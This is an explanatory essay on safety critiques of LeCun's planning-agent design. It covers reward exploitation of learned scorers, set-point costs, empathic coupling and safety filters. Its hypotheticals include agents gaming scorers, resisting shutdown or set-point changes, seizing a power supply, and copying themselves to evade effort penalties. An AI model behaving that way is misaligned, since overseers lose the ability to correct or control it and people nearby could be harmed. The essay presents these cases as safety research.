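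Byrnes used the drips to illustrate what such a score permits, and said that an agent would not necessarily seek out heroin, just as he doesn't. One commenter suggested a better question for scoring a future: how would people today judge it if they were well informed and free from manipulation? That would rule out the drips. Byrnes agreed that one could easily improve on LeCun's wording. But the network would still have to learn the answers to the better question from examples.

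### Two ways to generalise wrongly

Even with good questions, the design relies on two learned functions to judge situations that are out of distribution, meaning unlike their training data. The frozen scorer learned from labelled video of a robot in a few settings, but it will have to judge whatever the agent sees for years afterwards. The critic, which learned from the intrinsic costs the agent has incurred so far, will have to judge plans unlike any the agent has tried.

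Byrnes calls both problems adversarial. In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input chosen, usually by an outside attacker, to make a network err. In this design, the agent itself chooses the input when it searches for a plan. Suppose the scorer rates one plan in a million far too highly. A planner that compares a hundred plans will almost never encounter one of these errors, but one that compares ten million will encounter about ten and pick one of them because it scores best. Measurements of learned scorers under heavy optimisation show this kind of failure.

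Byrnes's example for the scorer is an agent that gets a good score from watching films of happy people. It starts making its own films and, while editing them, finds that certain textures raise the score sharply. It now has a reason to play a meaningless film on a loop and to stop anyone from turning it off. Because the scorer is frozen, the developers can't teach that copy of the agent that the textures are worthless.

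To illustrate the problem with the critic, he imagines an agent that can invent new technology. Of the vast number of plans it could consider, the critic will rate some very highly only because nothing in its training resembled them. People would say that such a plan exploits a flaw in the critic, but the agent has no way to distinguish it from a brilliant idea.

LeCun's planner is less vulnerable to errors in the critic than this suggests, because it applies the intrinsic cost directly to each state it imagines and needs the critic mainly to estimate costs after the last one. But this also makes the frozen scorer easier to exploit, because the planner can search through imagined states for one that the scorer wrongly rates as low-cost, without ever making a film.

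A commenter objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost reads latent states rather than video frames. Byrnes granted that this might make the scorer generalise somewhat better, since a latent state could represent "the cook is in pain" more directly than pixels do. He thought it would make labelling harder, though. Raters can look at a picture of a man who feels physically well but is miserable, and say so. They can't look at a list of numbers and tell which of the two facts it represents. (He also wondered how a fixed function could go on reading latent states whose encoding changes with training.)

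Engineers could try to contain the damage by adding a penalty for plans unlike anything in the training data. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but thinks the simplest versions would severely limit an agent's ability to learn and do research. That would be a serious loss for an artificial scientist, but it matters much less for a kitchen robot, which doesn't need to come up with new ideas. LeCun expects his approach to be useful first in robots and factories.

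Engineers could also read the plan before the robot carries it out. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, an earlier analysis of the same paper, counts this as an advantage of agents that plan explicitly, because engineers could reject a plan that contains a disaster if they can decode the predicted states. Byrnes commented there that decoding these states looks extraordinarily hard, though he thought other designs would be worse. He has also suggested that engineers who could read the critic well enough might deal with both generalisation problems at once by checking directly what the agent finds attractive.

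### Leventov's altruism controller

Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes the same month in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). H-JEPA is the hierarchical version of LeCun's design. Byrnes had objected that an agent with both selfish and social drives would feel torn, with no guarantee that the social ones would win. Leventov thinks this conflict may be useful. He argues that people feel torn all the time and that a perfectly obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

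He proposes an extra module, the Altruism Controller, which learns how much the social and self-interested terms usually contribute to the cost in each kind of situation. Saving power and gathering information should dominate when a robot opens a cupboard to look for a knife, but human happiness should dominate when it plans a whole day around people. If the controller meets an unfamiliar situation, or a plan in which the self-interested terms contribute much more than usual, it makes the agent replan at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the planner.

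This would catch the charger plan if the robot's plans had normally depended on the cooks' welfare for a month. It would miss the film plan because the frozen scorer assigns that plan an enormous social benefit, so the controller would classify the agent as unusually altruistic. The module checks the balance between terms, but not whether each term measures what its name says.

To address the generalisation problems, Leventov suggests adding many components to the critic, each trained to judge whether a plan respects a human discipline such as ethics, physics or game theory. He acknowledges that people disagree about these disciplines and that the work would resemble a Manhattan Project more than ordinary AI research, and he is unsure whether a network could learn the disciplines from examples. He also concedes that his controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, though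 he adds that such a robot could tamper with the "immutable" cost as well.

Byrnes replied that he would not know what code to write. He simplified the problem by supposing that only one person's opinion mattered, that of Alice, who is sure she knows good philosophy and good physics when she sees them. Even without any disagreement between people, he had no idea, "not even vaguely", how to turn the proposal into a program. His answer slightly overstates the difficulty of programming the controller, because comparing one set of terms with another is easy enough to program. But the objection does apply to the critic components, which would bring back the two generalisation problems for every discipline.

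### What human kindness proves

Byrnes does not think the problem is hopeless. People have inborn drives and are sometimes kind, so some set of inborn drives can lead to kindness. He guesses that the human brain's equivalent of an intrinsic cost would fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, though nobody knows what those lines would be. In *Reward Function Design*, a companion to a later post, he calls human social instincts an apparent existence proof.

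This argument gives LeCun considerable support. If Byrnes is right, a compact hardwired function can produce concern for others in a mind that learns almost everything else, which is close to what LeCun means when he compares guardrails to parental instincts. Byrnes calls the argument decent but not airtight. Human drives may produce kindness only in someone who grows up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed, and developers can't easily recreate those conditions for an AI.

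Byrnes and LeCun disagree most sharply about what to do first. Byrnes asks readers to imagine a scientist who proposes to engineer a new intelligent species and spends only a few sentences on whether it will care about people. Byrnes would want all other work on the project to stop until somebody had settled that question. If the other work comes first, he argues, the world could end up with published instructions for building powerful, indifferent agents and none for building friendly ones. LeCun expects the guardrails to improve along with the rest of the machine, as brakes did with cars.

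### Byrnes's own search for a better function

In December 2025, Byrnes called for a new research field devoted to designing reward functions, which are intrinsic costs with the sign reversed (*We need a field of Reward Function Design*). He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has perhaps a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. Neuroscientists who work with AI similarly study how the cortex learns from rewards and mostly ignore the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he locates the human reward function. He gives LeCun some credit for having a proposal, since most researchers in the area have none.

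One example shows why he thinks the job is hard. Punishing an AI for lying in practice means punishing it for getting caught, because the penalty applies only when somebody detects the lie. LeCun's cost would have a similar problem. It is computed from the agent's latent state, where a lie could show up even if nobody had noticed it, but engineers would have to train the lie detector on labelled examples, and they can label only the lies they know about.

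Byrnes set out his most detailed ideas in July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He borrows two mechanisms from his theory of human instincts. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is feeling good and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good about you and unpleasant to think that they feel bad about you, and he believes it leads to pride, honesty and respect for social norms. Both depend on what the agent believes about someone's feelings, so a machine would need concepts of human emotions that its reward function could detect. He leans towards letting the AI learn these concepts from a lot of video and having programmers find and label them inside the network. He would leave out the instincts that make people enjoy an enemy's pain.

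He thinks sympathy alone would lead back to the heroin drips, so the desire for approval has to hold it in check. But an agent that wants approval can get it by flattery or, once it is powerful enough, by brainwashing. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest. He therefore prefers to start instead from an inborn dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, and hopes the agent will come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and admits that it resembles him. Its main task would be to work out how the world could protect itself from dangerous AI and explain the options to people, who would then decide.

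This is his favourite plan, but he writes that he hates it and expects it to fail. He doesn't know how strong sympathy should be. He argues that some intermediate strength must be useful, because sympathy does nothing at zero strength and overrides everything else at full strength. It doesn't follow that any intermediate strength is safe. He also hasn't worked out how delight in understanding leads to honesty towards others, even in people. An agent might extend its sympathy to teddy bears, or withhold it from humans. Decent behaviour may also depend on some chance of being caught, which an agent far more capable than everyone around it would no longer face. He thinks some forms of pride could survive such an imbalance of power, but only in the right setup.

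Another dilemma applies to LeCun's choice to fix the cost while the critic keeps learning from it. If a fixed source of labels keeps training the agent on what is good, the agent will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If the training stops, the agent's understanding of the world keeps changing and its old reactions lose their meaning. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable but leans towards continued training, which is also LeCun's approach, mainly because human societies already live with that risk.

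### Whether trial and error could find it

Later in July, Byrnes renewed his criticism in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026; "RL" means reinforcement learning), and a footnote includes LeCun's AMI Labs in it. He now sorts the proposals people bring him into three groups: functions that would obviously be horrifying if an agent maximised them ruthlessly, ideals too vague to criticise, and trained networks that an agent would learn to fool. He puts LeCun's proposal in the first group. He expects developers to reduce a penalty on unusual plans as soon as it makes their agents disappointing.

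Byrnes ranks the dangers in almost the opposite order to LeCun, who considers language models uncontrollable and planners safe. Byrnes excludes language models from his argument because he thinks they choose what to do mostly by imitating people. He calls planners that minimise a hand-written cost terrifying, but he doesn't consider them certain to be fatal and thinks a solution probably exists.

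LeCun's best reply is that progress will be gradual, so engineers can find the right cost terms by correcting mistakes while the machines are still weak. Byrnes is willing to assume that bad behaviour will show up early enough, but he denies that anyone will know how to fix it. When a game-playing program cheats, the programmer blocks that particular trick, and the program's only goal is still to win. Blocking the trick is enough because the program can't do anything outside the game. He says researchers have been able to experiment on such programs for decades and still cannot make one that cares about people.

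Those decades are weaker evidence than he suggests. By his own account, hardly anyone has worked on reward functions, and a programmer trying to build a better board-game player has no reason to make it kind. We can conclude from this record that a good intrinsic cost does not turn up by accident, but we can infer much less about whether a serious effort would find one, or how long that would take.

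## The case for costs with a set point

A hardwired cost can keep falling as the agent gets more of something, such as praise, or it can be lowest at a target level and rise on either side of it, as discomfort does when a room gets too cold or too hot. Some researchers think the second form is much safer. Living bodies regulate temperature, water and blood sugar this way. Biologists call this homeostasis, and the target value of each quantity is its set point.

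LeCun's list includes costs with a set point and costs without one. A robot with a charged battery and no excessive force on its limbs can't reduce its "hunger" and "pain" costs any further. But his paper sets no level of praise, company or joy in those around the robot beyond which the corresponding costs stop falling.

### Reward as a return to the set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, expressed the idea mathematically. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal learns to get rewards, but usually takes the rewards as given. Physiologists' feedback models explain why a hungry animal eats, but not how it learns complicated ways to find food. Keramati and Gutkin joined the two by defining reward as movement towards the set point, an idea they took from the psychologist Clark Hull's drive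 theory.

They describe the body at time t by a list of N regulated quantities, H_t = (h_{1,t}, …, h_{N,t}), with set points H* = (h*_1, …, h*_N). The drive is a number that grows with the distance between the two:

$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^{\,n}}$$

The constants m and n determine how steeply the drive rises. If an action changes the body by K_t, its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

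$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

For a single quantity, such as stored energy, setting n = 4 and m = 2 makes the drive equal to the squared deviation from the set point. When the animal is 10 units short, one unit of food lowers the drive from 100 to 81, so the food is worth 19. When it is 2 units short, the same food lowers the drive from 4 to 1 and is worth 3. At the set point, one more unit raises the drive from 0 to 1 and is worth −1.

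When the drive depends on several quantities, a large need reduces the value of meeting a small one. Suppose energy is 10 units from its set point and temperature is 2 units from its own. The drive is √(10⁴ + 2⁴), or about 100.08. Correcting the temperature by one unit lowers the drive to about 100.005, so the correction is worth about 0.07. It would be worth 3 if energy were at its set point. Keramati and Gutkin count this in the theory's favour, because a starving animal neglects its other needs.

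This property would be dangerous in a kitchen robot. If the second quantity were the risk to a nearby cook, a robot with a nearly flat battery would gain almost nothing by reducing that risk. Engineers can avoid the problem by choosing n = 2 and m = 1, which adds up the squared deviations. Correcting one deviation is then worth the same regardless of the others.

### Why leaving and returning earns nothing

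A robot that earned a point for every unit of charge could run its battery down on purpose and then fill it again. Keramati and Gutkin's reward removes this incentive. Over T steps, the rewards add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

The intermediate drives cancel in the sum, so the total depends only on the first and last drives. A robot that moves one unit away from its set point and comes back gets −1 and then +1, for a total of zero.

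Because of this cancellation, a trip 50 units away and back also has a total reward of zero, since the agent loses 2,500 and then gains 2,500. An animal might not survive the trip. Keramati and Gutkin therefore need the agent to discount the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.9, going one unit away and back gives −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. Going 50 units away and back gives −250, even if each leg takes a single step.

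Their theorem compares all the paths that start from a given state and end at the set point. If γ is less than 1, the path with the most discounted reward is also the path with the least discounted deviation. The proof rearranges the sum of rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

Here w is the number of steps in the path. The starting drive D_0 is the same for every path, so the only way to raise the left side is to reduce the deviations on the right.

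The theorem assumes a fixed set point and an agent that discounts. Applying it to behaviour also requires the agent to sense its internal state correctly and estimate without bias how each outcome will change that state. Even then, the theorem concerns the total deviation and does not limit any single deviation. In a simulation, Keramati and Gutkin started 100,000 untrained agents 30 units from the set point and let each take 1,500 one-unit steps. The agents settled around the set point, but at least one first wandered 61 units away from it.

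LeCun's planner adds up the costs of predicted states directly, so it would count every step spent away from the set point even without discounting. For such a planner, the theorem is mainly useful for converting between two ways of scoring behavior. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent does to others on its way to the set point.

One uncapped bonus is enough to bring back the incentive to leave the set point. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a term T to the reward for very tasty food, regardless of need. With a squared drive, this has the same effect on eating as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nourishment in each portion. If K is 1 and T is 4, the agent eats until it is two units too full and then stops. But it now gains 4 each time it uses up a unit of energy and replaces it, because using the unit lowers its reward by 1 and replacing it adds 1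 + 4. Since LeCun's intrinsic cost is a sum, one open-ended reward for charging could have the same effect on a robot whose other battery term had a sensible set point.

Keramati and Gutkin say that extending their theory to social rewards and novelty, which aren't tied to any known regulated quantity, remains a key challenge. Those are the open-ended rewards on LeCun's list. The theory therefore fits best where a set point is easy to find, as with charge or temperature, and is little help to engineers deciding how much praise is enough.

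### The safety argument

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, has argued since 2017 that set points would make AI less dangerous. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas and Three Laws, 2025) starts from the story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips because more is always better. (Three Laws is a forum account.) If the machine's target is 100 paperclips, then 200 are as wrong as none. Once it has 100 and its other objectives are met, it can stop acting.

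They also want an agent to have several needs at once and to measure each by its squared distance from the set point, so that eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink. Suppose a robot can leave two needs 5 units short each, or meet one fully and leave the other 10 units short. The shortfalls add up to 10 either way, but their squares add up to 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the robot divides its effort between the two needs.

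A set point would help with some of the bad plans in Byrnes's criticism. His imagined social score was highest when drugged people constantly thanked the AI. If engineers gave praise a moderate set point, constant thanks would count as too much. A planner would also have no reason to look for meaningless textures that a learned scorer rated absurdly highly. It could still choose textures rated exactly at the set point if these were easier to produce than a contented cook.

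Pihlakas and his co-author also apply the argument to safety measures. An agent with an unlimited wish to be safe might spend all its resources checking that it had never harmed anyone, so they want each further check to be worth less to the agent than the last. They admit that an agent can get stuck in other ways. It might keep running between food and water without staying long enough to get much of either. If one need can never be met, the agent may spend all its effort on that need, because the cost is squared, until a person or a rule makes it give up.

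They also claim that a homeostatic agent assumes by design that its set points may change, so it has less reason than a maximiser to plan far ahead and no strong incentive to resist correction.

Squaring the deviation does not produce this assumption. Suppose a robot's set point for charge is 80% and its engineers want to lower it to 60%. If the robot scores the future by its present set point, every hour at 60% adds 20² = 400 to the predicted cost, which gives it a reason to stop the engineers. If it scores the future by whatever set point will then apply, it has no reason to resist 60%, but it has a reason to persuade them to choose a set point that is easy to meet. Pihlakas and Three Laws say that the agent should neither resist nor cause changes to its set points, and that the details still need work and testing. LeCun's intrinsic cost is immutable, so in his design adjustable set points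 would have to belong to the task cost.

### Whether agents learn to stop

A set point helps only if the agent acts on it. To test whether agents do, Pihlakas built a series of small grid worlds in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024, last revised November 2025). An agent moves around a five-by-five grid and can eat from food tiles. In the simplest world, more food is always better. In the homeostasis world, the agent still earns points for eating but loses points when it has too little or too much food in its body.

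Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three kinds of network. He ran 100 trials of each, with about a million training steps per trial, then tested the agents in unfamiliar layouts. He also tried GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, with only one trial per world. It had one practice episode, and the record of that episode stayed in its context during the test. For comparison, he included an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules.

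| Agent | More food is always better | Food has a set point |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| Trained agents, lowest to highest | 0.50 to 19.88 | −92.35 to −90.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 |

The best trained agents collected food almost perfectly when more was better. When food had a set point, they did about as badly as the random agent, and most did slightly worse. Training and testing them in the same layout raised the best score only to −72.91. The hand-written rules show that the task was feasible. So an engineer can put a set point into the reward and still get an agent that hasn't learned to keep to it.

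These agents learned from experience which actions brought reward. None used a world model to compare the predicted results of eating and waiting, as LeCun's planner would. The scores are therefore a reason for caution about learned policies, including the reactive mode in his design, but they don't show how well a planner would do.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and tested language models on the numbers alone. On each turn, a model received the current levels, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with the amounts to consume. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each did ten runs of 100 turns. A model earned one point per unit consumed. There was no penalty while a level stayed within 10 units of its target, but outside that band the model lost 10 points per turn for each unit of deviation. The levels also rose or fell at random by a few units.

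Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to control, but with two independent levels, both sometimes behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one level far above its target. In the most extreme run the researchers describe, GPT-4o mini had to keep two levels near 100. By turn 12 the second was 33 units too high. From turn 31 the model consumed 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and kept raising the amount with only occasional interruptions. On turn 99 it consumed 325 units, which earned 325 points against a penalty of about 110,000. The level ended nearly 11,000 units above its target, although the model could have lowered it at any time by consuming nothing and waiting.

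In another task, each model divided up to ten units per turn between two goods. Each additional unit of a good was worth less than the one before, and a separate penalty discouraged imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split but gave everything to the first good from turn 11. The first good's total rose to 1,076 while the second's stayed at 154. An explicit hint about balance improved the results but did not prevent such failures.

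Pihlakas and Kuriakose call these failures systematic and compare them to runaway optimisation, but they report no failure rates, so it is hard to know how common the extreme runs were. They suggest several causes. The models may fall back on maximising when unsure, or continue the pattern of their own recent answers. The run that rose by fives looks more like the second. A model that gains 325 points but incurs a penalty of 110,000 is not maximising its reward.

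Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. The result still helps LeCun's argument, because the models received the set points as text and nothing in their design forced them to choose the answer with the best predicted score. A planner that compared consuming 325 units with consuming none would have found the difference at once.

### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

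An agent that regulates only its own body has no reason to help others unless helping benefits it. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, looked for the smallest change that would give such an agent a reason to help. They based their first experiment on studies of capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none.

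In the simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can't reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor can eat or pass food to the Partner. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, the episode ends in failure.

The researchers trained the Possessor under four conditions. In the first, its reward depended only on its own energy. In the second, it could also see the Partner's level, which they call cognitive empathy. In the third, it could not see that level, but the Partner's drive counted towards its own:

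$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\, D_{\text{partner}}$$

They call this affective empathy. The fourth condition combined the two.

Seeing the Partner's need did not lead the Possessor to share. Under the first two conditions it rarely passed food, and the episodes stayed short. When the drives were coupled, the Possessor kept both agents alive. It passed food very often as a precaution if it couldn't see the Partner's level, but with both kinds of empathy it passed food mostly when the Partner needed it. Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger worlds. In one, an agent with too little energy could no longer move, and its partner learned to fetch food for it.

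The result is unsurprising, since only the coupled agent got a reward for its partner's recovery. But it shows that an accurate model of someone's needs is not enough. This matters for LeCun's design because a better world model would improve only the accuracy. The coupling can also give a social drive a set point. The agent tries to bring its partner's energy to the right level, and overfeeding counts as a failure if the drive penalises excess.

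The weight of 0.5 on the Partner's drive determines when the Possessor shares. With a squared drive, a Possessor that is 2 units short gains 3 by eating one unit of food. If the Partner is 3 units short, passing the food lowers the Partner's drive by 5 but gains the Possessor only 2.5, so the Possessor eats. If the Partner is 4 units short, passing the food gains the Possessor 3.5, so it shares. Engineers would have to choose this weight for every person and every need, and people's needs are harder to measure than a simulated energy level.

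The coupled agents in these experiments received their partner's true internal state as part of the reward. A follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), made the task more realistic by having agents learn to infer a partner's state from its outward expressions, and helping emerged as their inferences improved. A robot would need a similar ability to respond to a cook's pain, but its social drive would then depend on a learned reading of her face.

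Yoshida and Man also give their agents what they call a vulnerable body, which becomes harder to maintain as its condition worsens. The idea goes back to a 2019 paper by Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They proposed robots that have soft, sensitive bodies and must keep themselves within the limits of survival, so that the machines have something to lose.

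Making a robot vulnerable could make it less safe. A robot that can be damaged has a reason to be careful, but it also has a reason to guard against people, as Byrnes argued of a cost on pain. In Yoshida and Man's first condition, a vulnerable agent with no coupling to its partner let the partner starve. Any safety their approach offers to others comes from the coupling, and an engineer could couple a robot's cost to a person's welfare without making the robot vulnerable.

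### The objection from certainty

The main objection to set points is that an agent can always do more to make sure it stays on target. A robot that has reached its target of exactly 100 paperclips may still lose some to a thief or a fire, or may have miscounted. It can count them again, lock the door and post a guard. Each step makes a deviation a little less likely, so there is no limit to the resources that could help the robot secure even a limited target.

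The charger example from the previous section shows how the cost of effort limits the precautions a robot takes. There, the expected cost of a flat battery over thirty nights was 6. Suppose the robot can take a series of precautions, each of which halves the remaining risk. The first reduces the expected cost by 3, the second by 1.5 and the third by 0.75. If the effort of each precaution adds a cost of 1, the robot takes only two. A robot that plans 300 nights ahead takes five, and one that plans 3,000 nights ahead takes nine.

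A set point therefore reduces the incentive to gather resources, because each further precaution is worth half as much as the one before. If the robot instead earned a fixed reward for every unit of stored charge, the hundredth battery would be worth as much as the first. But the robot stops only because precautions have a cost. If they had none, it would never stop, and a more capable robot that could take each one at a cost of 0.01 would take nine even over thirty nights.

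The later precautions may also be much more drastic than the first. A robot might begin by locking away the charger and end by taking control of the building's power supply. The second step could take the robot little effort but cause everyone else a lot of trouble.

In an addendum, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* concedes that building guarantees against future risks can be an unbounded objective, but argues that such objectives become safer when they compete with the agent's other needs. If the robot also has set points for the cooks' comfort and for the electricity available to the rest of the building, taking over the power supply pushes both far from their targets, and the squared costs rise quickly. This is a good reply wherever the cost includes a term for whatever the precaution would damage, but engineers still have to think of those terms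 beforehand, which is the problem Byrnes raised.

Engineers who make the agent lazy, by penalizing every action, still have to foresee that it could build a tireless helper, or copy itself without the part of its program that penalizes effort. The agent would be penalized only for making the helper or copy, which would then do all the later work. To prevent this, engineers have to make the agent answerable for everything its helpers do, by scoring the predicted state of the world as well as the agent's own effort. LeCun's cost module already scores predicted states, so it suits this remedy, provided that the world model can predict what a helper will do.

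Another remedy is to build the tolerance into the forecast. The robot would assign zero cost to any plan with less than, say, a 2% risk of a flat battery, so it would gain nothing by reducing the risk further. But it would also have no reason to prefer the modest plan. Leaving the charger in its socket and seizing the power supply would both have zero cost, and the planner might return whichever it found first. Adding a small cost for effort would usually lead the planner to leave the charger in its socket, but only as long as seizing the power supply took more effort.

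## The case for enforced limits instead of weighted costs

A set point changes the shape of a cost, but the planner still adds that cost to all the others and picks the plan with the lowest total. If the other costs outweigh it, the robot will carry out a plan that its world model predicts will hurt someone. Engineers in safe control, the study of how to keep machines out of dangerous states, prefer a hard limit, which rules out any plan that violates it, however well the plan scores otherwise. A group of AI researchers wants to apply the same principle to powerful AI in general, an approach they call "guaranteed safe AI".

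LeCun's 2022 equations contain no enforced limit, and they leave four ways for a fixed harm term to stop constraining the agent's actions.

### Four openings in the equations

The most obvious weakness of LeCun's costs is that they are "linearly combined", so a large enough reduction in task cost can offset any amount of predicted harm. The planner also adds costs over time. Suppose one route scores 0.9 for harm at one step and zero at the other 99, while another scores 0.01 at each of 100 steps. The totals are 0.9 and 1.0, so the planner chooses the route with one very dangerous step.

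The configurator can also weaken the guarantee, because it sets the weights on the cost terms. Training cannot change the blade term itself, but none of the equations gives its weight a minimum, and at a weight of zero the "immutable" term has no effect. If engineers trained the configurator to get tasks finished, training would favour low weights on whatever slows the robot down.

The critic adds a learned term to the same sum. Suppose the robot watches experienced chefs routinely brush past each other with knives and infers that they are trying to save time. If it adds that aim to the critic, as LeCun's design allows, the blade term stays the same, but the sum now also includes a term that favours squeezing past.

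In the reactive mode, costs do not affect the choice of action, so even a very large weight on harm would not change the robot's next movement.

Engineers could freeze the weights, cap the critic's output and drop the reactive mode. The planner would still trade harm against the task.

### A price and a limit

Suppose the robot is choosing between two plans. Plan A has a predicted harm of 0.2 and a task cost of 0.1. Plan B has no predicted harm and a task cost of 0.5. If w is the weight on harm, plan A wins when

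$$0.2\,w + 0.1 < 0.5$$

which means when w is below 2. Above 2, plan B wins. Engineers might therefore set w to 3 and consider the matter settled. But if a different job raised plan B's task cost to 5, plan A would win at any weight below 24.5. A weight that is high enough for one job may be far too low for the next.

A hard limit avoids this problem. If engineers forbid any plan with predicted harm above 0.1, the planner discards plan A before it compares task costs, regardless of the weights or the urgency of the job.

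But the limit applies to predicted harm. If the world model wrongly predicts a harm of 0.05 for plan A, the plan passes, and the planner chooses it for its lower task cost. A weighted cost can do better here. With w at 10, plan A would total 0.6 even with the wrong prediction, and the planner would still choose plan B. So a limit stops a low task cost from outweighing predicted harm, but it can protect people less well than a heavily weighted cost when the prediction is wrong.

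A bare limit has two other weaknesses. It treats a harm of 0.09 and a harm of zero as equally acceptable, so engineers may want to keep a weighted harm term to rank the plans that pass. It also doesn't settle which plan to choose when every plan exceeds it. If a cook trips and falls towards the robot, all the available plans may have a predicted harm above 0.1, and the robot still has to do something.

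### Shields and barrier functions

Control engineers handle that last problem by pairing the limit with an emergency behaviour. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter as having three parts: a monitor that checks whether a proposed action is safe, a fallback policy that steers away from danger, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. The filter works with any controller because it checks only the actions the controller proposes. It can therefore check the output of both LeCun's reactive mode and his planner, whatever weights the configurator sets.

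Pandya and colleagues list several ways to build such a filter, including model-predictive shielding and control barrier functions. A shield for the kitchen robot might work like this:

1. The planner proposes a step towards the board.
2. The shield simulates the step, and then simulates an emergency routine that lowers the blade and brakes.
3. If the simulated robot comes to rest without touching anyone, the real robot takes the step. Otherwise it starts the emergency routine at once.

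The robot starts in a state from which the emergency routine works, and the shield permits only steps that lead to another such state, so the robot always has a safe way to stop. This holds if the simulation is accurate, which includes predicting the cooks' movements or at least allowing for the worst they might do.

A control barrier function replaces the simulated emergency stop with a number h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the robot, h could be the distance from the blade to the nearest person minus half a metre. Engineers then allow only actions that satisfy

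$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(s_t)$$

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.2, a robot that is 1 metre outside the forbidden zone may come at most 20 centimetres closer in the next step, then 16, then about 13. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, because each value is at least a fixed fraction of the one before.

This works only if the robot has a permitted action in every safe state. A fast-moving arm may have none, because it needs more room to brake than the rule leaves, so a good barrier function has to account for speed. Engineers also need a formula for h and a reliable model of how actions change it. They have both for a robot arm among fixed obstacles, but nobody has a formula for how close a bag of sweets is to spilling.

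### Learning where the point of no return lies

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter for dangers that people can recognise in a picture but cannot write down as a formula. The filter builds on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a standard method in control theory that finds the states from which a machine can no longer avoid failure.

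The method uses a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if the state s is already a failure, and a safety value V(s), which is negative if failure has become unavoidable:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows when the machine takes action a in state s. Suppose the blade is 30 centimetres from a cook but the arm needs 40 centimetres to stop. The margin is still positive because nobody has been cut, but the value is negative because the arm can't stop in time. The formula uses the worst margin along the best available path instead of adding margins up, so a long stretch of safe movement can't compensate for one collision.

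Nakamura and colleagues applied this to the latent states of a world model. They trained the model on recordings of a robot, including recordings of failures. People labelled the images that showed failures, and a classifier was trained on those labels to compute ℓ from a latent state. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, entirely within the world model's predictions, to learn an approximate V and a fallback policy for avoiding failure. When the robot runs, the filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. It allows the action if V for that state is above a small threshold and otherwise runs the fallback policy.

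The first test of the filter used a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Out of 250 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, the filter working from images avoided it in 240, and a version given the car's true position avoided it in 246.

Their second test compares a limit with a weighted penalty. A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push or tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The researchers trained a controller with a reward for lifting the green block and a penalty for toppling a red one, and tried a range of weights to get the best performance they could. The controller knocked over a red block in 18 of 50 runs (36%). Adding the filter reduced this to 10 runs (20%) and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%. With so few failures in either case, the size of the safety benefit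 is uncertain.

Another kind of limit, which blocked actions whose estimated risk of failure was above a threshold, did much worse in the same test. With the threshold at 0.1, the robot toppled a block in 28% of runs and left 4% unfinished. At 0.05, it still toppled one in 22% of runs and left 70% unfinished. Engineers who replace a weight with a limit may therefore have to tune a threshold instead, and a small change in it can keep the robot from finishing most runs.

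In a test on a real arm, the robot had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers deliberately trained a bad controller on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four runs only a single sweet fell out. A well-trained controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter does not interfere with good behaviour.

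The theory behind the filter offers an assurance only relative to the training data of the world model and the classifier, and only if V is computed exactly. Nakamura and colleagues say their working version has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the approximate V can all contain errors.

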